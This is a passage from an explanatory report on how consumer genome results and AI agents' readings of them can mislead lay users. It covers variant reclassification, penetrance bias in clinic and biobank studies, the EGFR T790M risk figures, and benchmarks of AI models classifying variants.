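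Some laboratories divide VUS into three subclasses. A VUS-high variant falls just short of likely pathogenic, a VUS-mid variant has balanced evidence or none, and a VUS-low variant falls just short of likely benign. At the four laboratories that Bennett and colleagues studied, VUS-high variants changed most often, at 10.2%, and were only 1.4 times as likely to move toward benign as toward pathogenic. VUS-mid variants were 6 times as likely to move toward benign, and VUS-low variants 9 times. No VUS-low variant became pathogenic or likely pathogenic during the study, although a few turned out to affect the risk of a common disease. For example, laboratories reclassified one variant from a possible cause of a rare single-gene diabetes to a likely risk factor for type 2 diabetes.

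A lay user who sees the label "VUS-low" therefore has good reason not to worry about the variant, but the label is often missing. Some of the four laboratories combined the subclasses into a single VUS category on patient reports, and each laboratory used its own definitions. ClinVar now accepts subclasses, and Mighton and colleagues expect the forthcoming classification standards to define them by points.

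### Differences by ancestry

People from groups that genetic research has neglected get uncertain results more often, because laboratories have less information about which variants are common in those groups. *Imprecision medicine* (2025) reviewed the records of 5,158 patients at two US medical centres. The ratio of variants of uncertain significance (VUS) to pathogenic or likely pathogenic variants differed up to threefold by self-reported race.

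It is less clear whether a VUS is also more likely to change in some groups than in others. In the study by Makhnoon and colleagues, Black patients made up 13.6% of the sample but 19.0% of those with a reclassified VUS, while Asian patients made up 6.3% of the sample and 3.5% of those with a reclassified VUS. *Reclassification of variants of uncertain significance by race, ethnicity, and ancestry* followed 1,034 VUS in people at risk of breast cancer. Laboratories reclassified 19% of VUS in White participants, 23% in Black participants and 27% in Asian participants, but these differences could easily have arisen by chance.

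*Variant of Uncertain Significance Patterns among Patients with Early-Onset Colorectal Cancer* found larger differences among 3,980 patients. At least one VUS changed for 18.2% of Asian patients, 12.2% of Black patients and 6.7% of White patients. These percentages appear to include patients who had no VUS. If so, the results would not conflict with the breast cancer study, because a group with more VUS would have more reclassifications even if each VUS were equally likely to change. Either way, an Asian or Black user is more likely than a White user to have a result that changes later.

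### Whether the change matters and whether patients hear about it

Even a change towards pathogenic often makes no difference to care. Makhnoon and colleagues found 27 such changes among 2,715 patients. Twelve of those 27 patients then had surgery or more intensive screening, or 0.4% of everyone in the study. Another eight had already taken the steps recommended for the new class, often because they had had cancer. For the other seven, the records were incomplete, too little time had passed or the patient had died.

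Downgrading a variant from a harmful class can also change a patient's diagnosis. *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation* (2025) cites a study of an inherited heart muscle disease in which 10% of patients no longer met the definition of the disease after a laboratory downgraded their variant.

Patients don't always learn that a classification has changed. In a national US survey that Ravi and colleagues cite, 40% of cancer genetic counsellors and 12.5% of oncologists said they often recontacted patients about reclassified results. In *Recontact in clinical practice*, an older survey of 20 genetics services in the United Kingdom, 16 said they recontacted patients occasionally and three said they did so routinely. Makhnoon and colleagues describe two patients who heard about a change at least three years late because the clinician who ordered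 the test had never passed it on.

*Imprecision medicine* found that at least 1.6% of the classifications in patients' health records were out of date compared with ClinVar. In 26 cases, the laboratory had updated ClinVar but nobody had told the patient. Under professional guidance, patients, clinicians and laboratories share responsibility for this. Andrew Stergachis, who led the study, objects in the Brotman Baty Institute's *Imprecision Medicine* that "the shared responsibility is no one's responsibility."

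According to *Ethical, legal, and policy dimensions and contentions for reanalysis and reinterpretation*, no law explicitly requires laboratories to review old results routinely, and no court has held anyone liable for failing to do so. In a survey it cites, 59% of clinicians thought laboratories should initiate these reviews, but only 39% of laboratory directors agreed. Someone who gives a consumer DNA file to an agent has even less protection, because there may be no clinician or clinical laboratory to send an update. The user has to remember to check for changes unless the software does so automatically.

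### PRISM and outdated results on Reddit

Ravi and colleagues built PRISM, the system that compares old and current ClinVar classes, to find people who might have missed an update. A language model read 3.9 million posts from 32 Reddit communities and selected 11,253 in which someone described a result whose interpretation might have changed. These made up 6.30% of posts in specialist genetics communities and 0.10% in general medical ones. Two researchers labelled a sample by hand and agreed with about 84% of the model's selections, but they could not measure how many relevant posts it had missed.

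Most of the 11,253 posts contained too little information to check. PRISM matched only 399 to a ClinVar classification. Of these, 237 had not changed, 123 appeared to have changed, and 39 had no usable history or a non-standard label. Of the 123 apparent changes, 112 were to conflicting classifications, and only five were from uncertain to pathogenic or likely pathogenic, the change most likely to affect care.

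The true number of changes was smaller. PRISM compared one laboratory's past submission with ClinVar's current overall classification, so it could count an old disagreement between laboratories as a new one. The researchers later checked archived monthly copies of ClinVar and found that only 45 of the 123 variants had changed or first appeared after the person's test. They also found that 74 of the 112 apparent changes to "conflicting" were not real changes.

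A clinician reviewed 30 PRISM draft messages and judged only half of them fit to send. Twelve of the rejected drafts were accurate but had problems such as inconsistent advice about whom to consult, needless repetition and statements about what a doctor might do. Only one of the three drafts about a change from uncertain to pathogenic or likely pathogenic was fit to send. The researchers had included as many of the rarest and most serious changes as they could, and only one clinician rated the drafts, so the 50% figure may not hold for other cases. Still, an agent that correctly reports a new classification may give poor advice about what to do next.

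### How an agent's information goes out of date

An agent may answer from what its language model learned in training. That information is no newer than the training data, and it can be much older if most of the papers and web pages about a variant predate its reclassification. Other agents look variants up in a copy of ClinVar stored on the user's computer. ClinVar updates every week, so the copy soon starts to go out of date. A live query of ClinVar avoids both problems, but it returns only what laboratories have submitted, and they don't always update their submissions when they reclassify a variant.

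Searching the web for a variant's current class is less reliable than querying ClinVar directly. Ravi and colleagues compared PRISM, which queries ClinVar, with two general agents that searched the web. PRISM gave the correct current class for 83 of 84 variants, while Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave it for 69. On a second set of 74 variants, PRISM was correct for 73 and Codex, running GPT-6 Astra, was correct for 53. Codex declined to answer for 17 of the remaining 21, which is safer for a user than a wrong class.

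Old information is still right about most variants. To prepare their test posts, Ravi and colleagues compared past submissions with current classes for about 4.2 million ClinVar variants, and 184,152 (4.4%) differed. Of the 118,375 that passed further checks, 96.9% were now classed as conflicting. The comparison had the same weakness as PRISM's, so some of those conflicts were probably not new. An agent with an old copy of ClinVar is therefore more likely to miss a disagreement between laboratories than a reversal from pathogenic to benign.

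A lay user can ask the agent where it found a classification and when that source was last updated. If the agent can't answer, the user should assume that the classification came from the model's memory and look up the variant's classification, review stars and evaluation date on ClinVar. Users should doubt a pathogenic classification with no stars more than one that an expert panel has reviewed, even if the agent described both in the same words. A recent download date doesn't mean that anyone has evaluated the variant recently.

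The user also has to find the right ClinVar record. Consumer files identify variants by rs number, and one rs number can cover several changes at the same position. In the trial of PRISM on artificial posts, 476 of the 1,389 rs numbers it looked up, about a third, matched more than one record. A user can choose between the records by comparing the DNA letters in the file with those in each record, but this can be confusing if the file reports the opposite DNA strand.

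The query for a VUS is worth repeating from time to time. Among the VUS that Mersch and colleagues followed, the median time to an amended report was 1.17 years for changes towards benign and 1.86 years for changes towards pathogenic. In the Southern California study, the median for all reclassified variants was 3.55 years, and one took 20.2 years. A user who checks once a year would catch most changes within a year of their appearing in ClinVar, as long as the agent queries ClinVar itself or first downloads a new copy, since an old copy will still list the old class.

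## Population studies of how often carriers fall ill

An agent can classify a variant correctly and still overstate its risk by using a penetrance figure that is too high. Most older figures come from families who went to a clinic because someone was ill, so they tend to be too high. Biobanks hold DNA and health records from large numbers of volunteers, so researchers can look for carriers whether or not they are ill. Biobank figures are usually lower, sometimes many times lower, but they tend to underestimate the risk.

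These studies show how far an agent's figure can be from the truth, but not whether a user would notice.

### Why studies of affected families overstate risk

Bayes' rule also gives penetrance:

P(disease | variant) = P(variant | disease) × P(disease) ÷ P(variant)

In an invented population of a million people, the disease affects 1%, or 10,000 people, and 2% of those patients, or 200, carry the variant. In the whole population, 0.1%, or 1,000 people, carry it. Penetrance is the share of those 1,000 carriers who have the disease, which is 20% (2% × 1% ÷ 0.1%).

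A clinic sees only some of the 1,000 carriers. Suppose it finds the 200 who are ill and, by testing their relatives, another 100 who are healthy. It would calculate a penetrance of 200 ÷ 300, or 67%. This leaves out the other 700 healthy carriers, who had no reason to take a test, so the clinic has in effect used too small a value for P(variant).

Testing every relative doesn't solve the problem. Imagine 100 pairs of siblings who all carry this variant. With a true penetrance of 20%, both siblings fall ill in 4 pairs, one does in 32 and neither does in 64. A study that recruits through patients includes only the 36 pairs with at least one ill sibling, in which 40 of the 72 carriers are ill, or 56%. Researchers can correct for this by counting only the siblings of each patient. Each of the 40 patients has one sibling, and 8 of those siblings are ill, which gives the correct 20%.

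This distortion is called ascertainment bias. *The effect of ascertainment on penetrance estimates for rare variants* used simulations to show a high risk of overestimating penetrance when researchers recruited families unsystematically or did not correct for this bias.

*Characterizing the pathogenicity of genetic variants* gives two more reasons why early estimates run high. One is the winner's curse, in which small studies are more likely to report a link when chance has made it look strong. The other is that people in family and clinic samples tend to share additional causes of the disease, such as other genes or their surroundings. The higher figure may be correct for those families, but applying it to other people is a mistake.

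### What researchers found in biobanks

Mount Sinai's *Most “Pathogenic” Genetic Variants Have a Low Risk of Causing Disease* (2022) describes the broadest study, which a team led by Iain Forrest published in JAMA that year. The team searched the DNA of 72,434 people in two biobanks, BioMe in New York and UK Biobank, and then looked for matching diagnoses in their health records. Pathogenic variants had an average penetrance of 6.9%, compared with 0.85% for benign ones. Of the 5,360 variants studied that were either pathogenic or predicted to disable a gene, 89% raised the carrier's risk by five percentage points or less.

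The 6.9% figure is an average over variants for 157 diseases, so an agent would be wrong to give it as any particular user's risk. Pathogenic variants in *BRCA1* and *BRCA2* averaged 38%. Individual *BRCA* variants ranged from 0% to 100%, but this range is probably due mostly to small samples, not biology. The study covered 37,780 variants in 72,434 people, so many variants must have had very few carriers, and a variant with one carrier can only have a measured risk of 0% or 100%.

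Wright, West and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Pathogenicity, Penetrance, and Expressivity of Putative Disease-Causing Variants*, looked at single variants in 379,768 UK Biobank participants of European ancestry. They inspected the array signals for 4,585 rare variants and kept the 1,244 that the array appeared to read reliably. They then tested each variant against 401 traits. Only 27 showed a clear association, although a variant with few carriers could easily have a real effect that the study missed. For several variants they could compare the result with earlier estimates:

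| Gene and outcome | Earlier estimate | UK Biobank estimate |
|---|---|---|
| *HNF4A* (R114W), diabetes by age 40 | Up to 75% | Under 10% |
| *HOXB13*, prostate cancer | 20-fold risk | Odds ratio of 4.09 |
| *PALB2*, breast cancer | Odds ratio of 11.3, for a similar variant in Finnish families | Odds ratio of 4.55 |
| *PER3*, time of sleep | 4.2 hours earlier | 8 minutes earlier |

The clinic data on R114W covered only 26 patients and 24 of their relatives, while UK Biobank had 122 carriers. Wright and colleagues conclude that R114W might still be the main cause of a patient's diabetes, but that finding the variant by chance in a healthy person would not predict diabetes.

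*Reduced penetrance of MODY-associated HNF1A/HNF4A variants but not GCK variants* (Mirshahi, Colclough and colleagues, 2022) extended this comparison to three genes that account for most single-gene diabetes. The study included 1,742 patients referred for testing, 2,194 of their relatives, 132,194 people in a US health system and 198,748 in a UK cohort. About one person in 1,500 in the unselected US and UK groups had a pathogenic variant in one of the genes. According to *Maturity onset diabetes of the young and beyond*, a 2025 review, carriers of *HNF1A* and *HNF4A* variants in the general population had a fifth to a third of the diabetes risk seen in the clinic.

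The third gene, *GCK*, was an exception and had much the same effect in both settings. The review suggests this is because *GCK* works as the body's glucose sensor, and a harmful variant raises the level at which the body holds blood glucose. So a user can't correct an agent's figure by dividing every clinic estimate by four.

### A disease can't be rarer than its cause allows

Researchers can also test a penetrance claim without following any carriers. Eric Minikel and colleagues did this in 2016 for prion disease, a fatal brain disease that variants in the gene *PRNP* can cause. They counted supposedly harmful *PRNP* variants in ExAC, a large public collection of DNA data. *The effect of ascertainment on penetrance estimates for rare variants* reports that the variants were 30 times as common as the number of prion disease cases would suggest. Either many of the variants were harmless or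 most carriers never fell ill. For three variants, the lifetime risk was below 10%.

*Predictors for a dementia gene mutation based on gene-panel next-generation sequencing* applied the method to early-onset dementia. If the reported variants for early-onset Alzheimer's disease nearly always caused it, about 26 should have appeared among the 141,352 people in gnomAD, the catalogue of variant frequencies, but the researchers counted 182. For early-onset frontotemporal dementia, they expected 51 and counted 36, which is consistent with high penetrance.

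A lay user could do a simple version of this check. If one person in 1,000 carries a variant and only one in 10,000 ever gets the disease, at most 10% of carriers can get it, even if the variant causes every case. An agent that reports a 70% risk for carriers must be wrong. The user needs the disease's lifetime risk and the share of people who carry the variant. For a rare dominant variant, that share is about twice the frequency gnomAD lists, because everyone has two copies of the gene. The check doesn't help with common diseases. Far more women get breast cancer than carry any one *BRCA1* variant, so the calculation gives a limit above 100%.

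Some prion variants do carry a very high risk (*Mortality of individuals with antemortem genetic testing for PRNP variants*). In *Mortality of Individuals With PRNP Variants Associated With Prion Disease*, Lian, Kotobelli and colleagues (2026) traced 404 people who had received a positive *PRNP* test in the United States, 206 of whom already had symptoms when they took it. Following only the people who were still well avoids counting illnesses that prompted the test. However, many healthy people seek a prion test because a relative had the disease, so this group may still have a higher risk than carriers in general.

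### More diseases and other populations

Later studies have found low average penetrance in several other conditions. *Effects of Rare Coding Variants in Severe Early-Onset Obesity Genes* used DNA from about 400,000 UK Biobank participants and found that many people with variants predicted to disable these genes were not obese. *Deleterious Variants Contribute Minimal Excess Risk in Large-Scale Testing* found that such variants added little excess risk among 486,956 people in Taiwan, which extends the evidence beyond the mostly European ancestry of UK Biobank participants.

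*The penetrance of rare variants in cardiomyopathy-associated genes* reports that most variants in these heart muscle disease genes had low penetrance, but some groups had higher penetrance. These included extremely rare variants, variants that cut the protein short in certain genes, and variants with enough evidence to be classified as definitely pathogenic. The average penetrance would falsely reassure a user whose variant belongs to one of these groups, and recognising that it does requires knowledge of genetics.

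Most biobank studies count someone as ill only if their records contain a diagnosis. In *Machine learning-based penetrance of genetic variants*, Forrest, Vy and colleagues instead estimated each person's probability of disease. They trained models for ten diseases on the health records of 1,347,298 people, applied them to a separate group with DNA data, and used the resulting probabilities to estimate penetrance for 1,648 rare variants in 31 genes. The penetrance estimates varied within every class of variant but were highest for pathogenic variants and those that disable a gene.

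This approach can detect illness even when no diagnosis was recorded, but it still depends on what doctors wrote down. It estimates the probability that someone's records fit a disease, which differs from a healthy person's chance of getting the disease later. An agent that confused the two would still have a precise number and a good citation, so a lay user would have little chance of catching the mistake.

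### How biobanks can understate risk

People who volunteer for a biobank tend to be healthier than average, and some carriers die before they can join. In *Influence of family history on penetrance of hereditary cancers* (2023), Jackson and colleagues estimated the effect of these early deaths by comparing women with men in UK Biobank. Both sexes inherit harmful *BRCA* variants equally often, but the variants cause far more early cancer in women. In the biobank, 0.34% of women and 0.38% of men had one, which suggests that about 11% of female carriers were missing because of early, fatal breast or ovarian cancer. The difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it could explain only a small part of the gap between estimates from biobanks and estimates from family studies.

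Penetrance also depends on age, because a carrier who is well at 55 may fall ill at 70. In the JAMA study, penetrance for late-onset diseases was 8.5% among people aged 20 or over and 10.3% among those aged 70 or over. A user therefore needs to check which ages a percentage covers before comparing it with another.

In *Response to Penetrance estimates of hereditary cancers in a population setting*, Jackson and colleagues estimated penetrance by age 60 in UK Biobank at 33.9% for *BRCA1* and 24.4% for *BRCA2*. The usual lifetime figure for breast cancer in women with a disabling *BRCA1* variant is 60% to 70%. Part of the difference is that the lifetime figure includes cancers that develop after 60. Jackson and colleagues report that penetrance at older ages was also below earlier estimates, but they were less sure of this because they had few older carriers.

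In *Penetrance estimates of hereditary cancers in a population setting*, Manchanda, Evans and colleagues (2024) objected to the earlier analysis. They argue that even carriers without a family history have average risks above the thresholds at which doctors offer treatment or screening, both for *BRCA* variants and for variants that cause Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that raises cancer risk. Jackson and colleagues reply that the larger dataset their critics prefer came mainly from cancer genetics clinics, though they accept that such data are essential for families who qualify for clinical testing.

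Both sides can be right, because a risk can be lower than the clinic figure and still high enough to act on. Jackson and colleagues themselves suggest in their 2023 paper that the true risk in the general population lies between the two kinds of estimate. If an agent told a woman with a confirmed *BRCA1* variant that most pathogenic variants are low-risk, she might skip screening she needs.

Missed diagnoses can matter even more. In *Long-term Penetrance of Disease Variants in Genes Prioritized for Genomic Newborn Screening*, Gold, Zouk and colleagues (2026) searched a Boston hospital biobank for adults with harmful variants in any of 54 genes for treatable inherited disorders, and found 82. Diagnosis codes, the standard labels that hospitals use for records and billing, showed signs of the relevant disease in 32 (39.0%). The full records showed symptoms or a diagnosis in 49 (59.8%). Fourteen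 of the undiagnosed carriers then came in for an examination, and three had more serious disease than their records suggested.

UK Biobank had only the codes, which identified disease in 51 of 665 carriers (7.7%). Gold and colleagues added the 20.8-point gap from Boston and arrived at 28.4%. This correction may be too large, because if the codes miss the same proportion of cases in both places, the UK figure rises only to about 12%. The Boston carriers were also hospital patients, and the researchers read only carriers' records, so some of the symptoms may have had other causes. The study gives good evidence that codes miss disease, but how much they miss in UK Biobank remains uncertain.

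Errors in the DNA data have a similar effect. If an array wrongly labels healthy people as carriers, or a laboratory has classed a harmless variant as pathogenic, the study counts people without a disease-causing variant as carriers. This lowers the apparent penetrance of the variants that do cause disease.

### Why family history raises a carrier's risk

Two people with the same variant can have different risks because their other genes and their surroundings differ. Relatives share much of both, so a relative's illness is evidence about the carrier's own risk.

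Suppose carriers of a variant fall into two equally large groups. In one group 60% fall ill and in the other 20% do, so the average is 40%. A woman has inherited the variant from her mother, and both belong to the same group. If her mother fell ill, they are three times as likely to be in the high-risk group as in the low-risk one. The daughter's risk is then three quarters of 60% plus one quarter of 20%, or 50%. If her mother instead reached old age without falling ill, the daughter's risk is 33% by the same reasoning.

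Users with several affected relatives should therefore be wary of an agent that quotes only a biobank average, as should users with none if it quotes only a clinic figure. Lay users can notice both problems. Having no affected relatives is weaker evidence of lower risk in small families, for adopted people, and when a breast cancer variant comes through the father, since men seldom get the disease.

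### The *EGFR* variant and the 25-fold risk

A study published in Science in September 2026 used data from more than 3.3 million 23andMe customers to examine T790M, a rare inherited variant in the gene *EGFR*. According to Harvard Medical School's *Rare Inherited Genetic Mutation Is One of Strongest Indicators Yet*, carriers have roughly 25 times the lung cancer risk of non-carriers. An agent that finds T790M in a user's file is likely to come across that figure, and it will need to know non-carriers' risk to turn it into an absolute risk.

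Suppose an agent uses 6% as the general population's lifetime risk of lung cancer. Multiplying by 25 gives 150%, which any user can see is impossible. Treating 25 as an odds ratio avoids this. A 6% risk is odds of 6 to 94, and multiplying those odds by 25 gives the carrier odds of 150 to 94, or a risk of about 61%. From a baseline of 1%, the same method gives about 20%.

The 25 in "25 times the risk" is probably an odds ratio, although the phrase describes a relative risk. Europa Press' *Una mutación hereditaria poco frecuente del gen EGFR* (2026) explains that the researchers compared people with and without lung cancer and checked whether T790M was more common in those with it. Studies of this kind normally produce odds ratios. A lay user could ask the agent which measure the study used, but few would know to ask.

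Choosing the baseline is harder because the increase in risk differs between smokers and people who have never smoked. Live Science's *Scientists identify rare genetic mutation that dramatically raises risk of lung cancer* puts the increase at 62-fold among people who had never smoked and 11-fold among smokers. The 25-fold increase in Park (2026), *A Genetic Mutation May Help Explain Lung Cancer in Nonsmokers*, combines the two groups, but the article reports it as applying "regardless of whether they smoked", which an agent could take to mean that the number fits everyone. Each increase should be applied to a baseline for the same group. *Cancer Predisposition Genes in Adolescents and Young Adults (AYAs)* gives a lung cancer risk of 0.2% for non-smokers and about 23% for smokers. The 6% and 1% baselines in this table are only illustrations.

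| Baseline | Increase | Simple multiplication | Risk if the increase is an odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6%, everyone | 25 | 150% | 61% |
| 1%, a low-risk group | 25 | 25% | 20% |
| 6%, everyone | 62, never smoked | 372% | 80% |
| 1%, never smoked | 62, never smoked | 62% | 39% |
| 0.2%, non-smokers | 62, never smoked | 12% | 11% |
| 23%, smokers | 11, smokers | 253% | 77% |

The 80% in the third row comes from combining a result for people who never smoked with a baseline that includes smokers. With a matching baseline, the risk for someone who never smoked is between 11% and 39%. The 80% figure doesn't look wrong in itself, so a user could catch the mistake only if the agent showed its baseline or if the user noticed that it never asked whether they smoked.

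Even the published baselines don't fit the new study well. The 23% baseline risk for smokers is 115 times the 0.2% for non-smokers, but Live Science reports that among people without the variant, smokers were four times as likely as non-smokers to get lung cancer. The sources probably define smokers differently or count cancers over different periods. This makes both the 11% and the 77% doubtful, and a lay user would be unlikely to notice.

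An agent could also go wrong by multiplying the increases in risk. Smoking multiplies the risk by 4 and T790M multiplies a smoker's risk by 11, which makes 44. That is less than the 62 for carriers who never smoked, so smoking would appear to protect carriers. Europa Press reports that the researchers expressly reject this reading, and most users would find it absurd without being told. Alexander Gusev, one of the researchers, describes the combined risk as the sum of the two. If a non-smoker without the variant has a risk of 1 unit, smoking adds 3 and T790M adds 61, so a carrier who smokes has a risk of 65. This is the highest risk of any group, but only about 16 times the risk of a smoker without the variant, which is 4.

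Older studies of T790M relied on affected families. *Prevalence and Clinical Implications of Somatic and Germline EGFR Mutations*, a 2026 review, describes one that found 91 carriers of inherited *EGFR* variants in 39 families. Of those carriers, 50 (55%) had lung cancer, but the review warns against treating this figure as penetrance in the general population. An agent's one-line summary might leave out that warning, though a user who followed a link to the review could find it.

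Some scientific papers also confuse absolute and relative risk. *Cancer Predisposition Genes in Adolescents and Young Adults (AYAs)* gives non-smoking carriers of T790M a 31% risk of lung cancer. Another review, *Familial Lung Cancer*, describes what appears to be the same result as a "31% risk increase". A literal 31% increase on a baseline risk of 0.2% would give a risk of about 0.26%. An agent that relied on this wording would understate the risk more than a hundredfold, and a user who checked the source would find the same wording there.

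A carrier can make a sensible decision without knowing their exact risk. T790M is rare enough that a result from an array needs a confirmatory test. The researchers advise people with several relatives who have had lung cancer to see a genetic counsellor. They also say further studies must confirm whether scanning carriers' lungs would help them. An agent that tells a user to book regular scans therefore goes beyond the evidence, whichever risk figure it gives.

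## Tests of AI models on variant interpretation

An agent can retrieve a current ClinVar entry and a sound penetrance study and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Researchers have measured how often this happens by giving AI models questions, variants or whole cases with known answers. Error rates range from about 2% on multiple-choice questions to half or more when a model has to weigh published evidence and name the exact class. The tests indicate the number and kinds of errors a user would face, but they did not measure whether lay people noticed the errors.

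Most tests on variants used models from 2024 and 2025. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably score higher.

### A search for missed diagnoses

OpenAI's *Using AI to help physicians diagnose rare genetic diseases affecting children* (2026) describes a study published in NEJM AI in June. Researchers from Boston Children's Hospital, Harvard and OpenAI tested o3 Deep Research, a 2025 model that searches the literature and reasons about what it finds, on 376 real patients' cases that specialists had failed to solve. Each case file contained the patient's symptoms and a filtered table of variants, with each variant's rarity, predicted effect, ClinVar class and signal quality. Most files also covered both parents. The model had to propose the most plausible genetic explanation and justify it.

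At least two team members reviewed each candidate using the ACMG/AMP criteria. A candidate counted as a diagnosis only after a clinical laboratory confirmed the variant and the clinical team told the family. Eighteen cases (4.8%) met this standard: 10 of 100 children with neurodevelopmental conditions, 4 of 61 people with neuromuscular disease, 2 of 15 young people with early psychosis and 2 of 200 sudden unexpected deaths in childhood. Seven of the 18 diagnoses had already been made elsewhere but were missing from the team's records. In one psychosis case, the model inferred from a run of poor-quality readings that a stretch of chromosome 22 was missing. The table did not list the deletion, but sequencing later confirmed it.

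The team had first refined its method on solved cases. The model found the right gene and variant in both of two runs for 48 of 51 cases of various rare conditions, and the right diagnosis in both runs for 45 of 57 neuromuscular cases. In another 15 cases, it named the right gene every time but identified both disease-causing copies in only 12. Because the team used these cases to develop its prompts, the scores probably overstate the model's accuracy.

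The model also rated its own confidence. On the solved cases, its minimum score averaged 85.6 when it was consistently correct and 42.1 when its answer was incorrect or unknown. These scores were not calibrated probabilities, so 85.6 does not mean an 85.6% chance of being right. Some wrong answers may also have scored high despite the lower average. A lay user could reasonably treat a low score as a warning, but a high score would be weak evidence that the answer is right.

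The researchers did not measure how much work the model's false leads created, which matters most for a user without a team of experts. If the model proposed one explanation per case, 358 of 376 proposals, or 95%, led to no confirmed diagnosis. The share could be lower, because the model may have proposed nothing in some cases and some unconfirmed proposals may yet prove right. In the study, the proposals went to specialists rather than directly to families. Someone using an agent at home would see them directly, and a healthy person would have no symptoms to compare them with. OpenAI states that the study is not evidence that patients should use its models for diagnosis.

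### Scores on classifying variants

Other researchers have tested single steps of variant interpretation. In *CGBENCH*, Queen, Zhang and Zou (2025) gave models a scientific paper about a variant, asked which ACMG/AMP criterion the paper supported, and checked the answers against ClinGen's expert records. In *VariantBench*, Basharat, Plotkin and colleagues (2025) gave models population frequencies and computer predictions and asked them to classify the variant and explain why.

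Three papers test models on tumour variants, most of which patients acquire during life rather than inherit. In *Benchmarking large language models GPT-4o, llama 3.1, and qwen 2.5*, Lin, Kao and colleagues (2025) asked models to separate variants that matter for treatment from variants of unknown significance. They repeated the test with newer open models in *Open-Source vs Proprietary GPT Models for Cancer Variant Interpretation* (2026). In *Large language models for tumor genomic interpretation*, Yu, Darmofal and colleagues (2026) asked models which variants drive cancer.

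*Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports the most recent comparison of whole agents. The team built ClinGeX, an agent with 105 genomics skills, and compared it with o3 Deep Research and other systems.

| Test | Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen and colleagues | Pick the exact criterion a paper supports, 205 cases | Eight models from 2024 and 2025 | Best model, o4-mini: 42% of its chosen criteria were right |
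| Basharat and colleagues | Choose among five classes, 100 variants | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Opus | About 50% and 21% correct |
| Lin and colleagues | Relevant to treatment or of unknown significance, 10,506 tumour variants | GPT-4o, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 | 73%, 57% and 50% correct |
| Lin and colleagues, follow-up | The same 10,506 variants | gpt-oss 120b, gpt-oss 20b | 77% and 71% correct |
| Yu and colleagues | Cancer-driving or harmless, 13,470 tumour variants | GPT-5, o3-mini | F1 scores of 0.80 and 0.82 |
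| Zheng and colleagues | Choose among five classes after reading papers, 79 variants | o3 Deep Research, ClinGeX running DeepSeek-V4 | 49.4% and 89.9% correct |
| Gündoğdu Öğütlü and colleagues | Multiple-choice genetics questions | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97.7% correct overall |

Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 did no better than chance, since guessing would score 20% with five equally common classes and 50% with two. On the same kind of task, AlphaMissense, a specialised prediction program, had an F1 score of 0.90, higher than any language model Yu and colleagues tested. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1, and missed variants and false alarms both lower it.

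Scoring by exact class can make a model look worse than it is, because calling a pathogenic variant "likely pathogenic" counts as an error even though doctors often act on both. Confusing harmful variants with harmless ones was rarer, and ClinGeX did so only once in 79 variants.

Zheng and colleagues gave every system the relevant papers but blocked access to ClinVar, so that the test measured judgement rather than lookup. A user's agent can open ClinVar, so it should do better on well-studied variants. The 49.4% score is a better guide to performance on variants that experts have not yet classified. Performance also depends heavily on the software around a model. Biomni, another agent in the comparison, ran the same DeepSeek-V4 model as ClinGeX but scored no higher than o3 Deep Research. A user can therefore infer little about how well an agent classifies variants from the model it uses.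 The ClinGeX team designed both the agent and the test, so the test may have favoured its own system, though the answers came from outside expert panels.

Without knowing which system wrote each report, experts gave the top rating for acceptability to 88.6% of ClinGeX's variant reports and 32.9% (26 of 79) of o3 Deep Research's. Since 39 of o3 Deep Research's reports gave the right class, at least 13 appear to have reached it with faulty or incomplete support. A user who checked only the class against ClinVar would have accepted all of those.

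The multiple-choice test, on which the models scored nearly perfectly, is a much easier task because the question supplies the facts and the options include the answer. Memorised answers probably explain little of the result, since the models scored 97.0% on unpublished questions and 98.4% on published ones. All 23 errors were on 12 of the 100 questions, and 10 of the errors were on two questions. One was the question about Duchenne carrier risk, which requires Bayes' rule. The other asked for the smallest human chromosome, and half the attempts gave the old textbook answer, 22, instead of the correct answer, 21. An agent estimating risk from a genome must also combine probabilities and discard outdated facts.

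Results for late-2026 models are scarcer. One comes from the trial of PRISM, in which GPT-6 Astra searched the web for current ClinVar classes. In general medicine, *KlinikeBench* (2026) tested 31 models on 333 diagnostic tasks. To pass a task, a model had to reach the right diagnosis, take every necessary clinical action and ask every essential question. GPT-6 Astra passed 24.3% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 28.8%. This strict standard suits genome reports because an agent that never asks about family history can classify a variant correctly and still give the wrong risk.

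None of these tests scored whether a model chose the right penetrance figure for a healthy carrier, so it is still unknown how often agents classify a variant correctly but overstate the carrier's risk.

### When models overclassify

Some models often overclassify variants, putting them in a more harmful or better-supported class than the evidence warrants, while others make the opposite mistake. In the 2025 tumour study, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 tended to call variants of unknown significance relevant to treatment. GPT-4o avoided this error for 94.1% of such variants but missed nearly half of the relevant ones. When Lin and colleagues asked the same three models to grade the strength of evidence, all three tended to grade it too high.

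The wording of the instructions can change whether a model tends to exaggerate risks or miss them. More detailed instructions raised Qwen 2.5's accuracy from 57% to 72%, but the model then dismissed nearly half of the relevant variants. A user who assumes that AI always exaggerates risks would sometimes dismiss a real one.

All three models overclassified a variant in the gene *MSH6* as pathogenic. The variant shifts the gene's reading frame, which usually ruins the protein, but this shift comes so near the end that it removes only the last two amino acids. The variant is also relatively common in the population. A lay user could look up its frequency but would have to know that a common variant is unlikely to cause a rare disease.

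Asking several models would not have exposed that mistake. Agreement was more informative on the simpler question of whether a variant was relevant. The three models gave the same answer for 26.3% of the variants, and 97.3% of those answers were correct. Agreement did not improve accuracy on one of the two sets where the models had to grade evidence.

Models can also accept evidence too readily. Queen and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether a paper met a particular criterion. It answered yes in 66% of cases, while expert curators did so in 43%. It rejected only 44% of the criteria that the curators had rejected. Some criteria count towards classifying a variant as harmless and others towards harmful, so wrongly accepting them can shift the classification in either direction.

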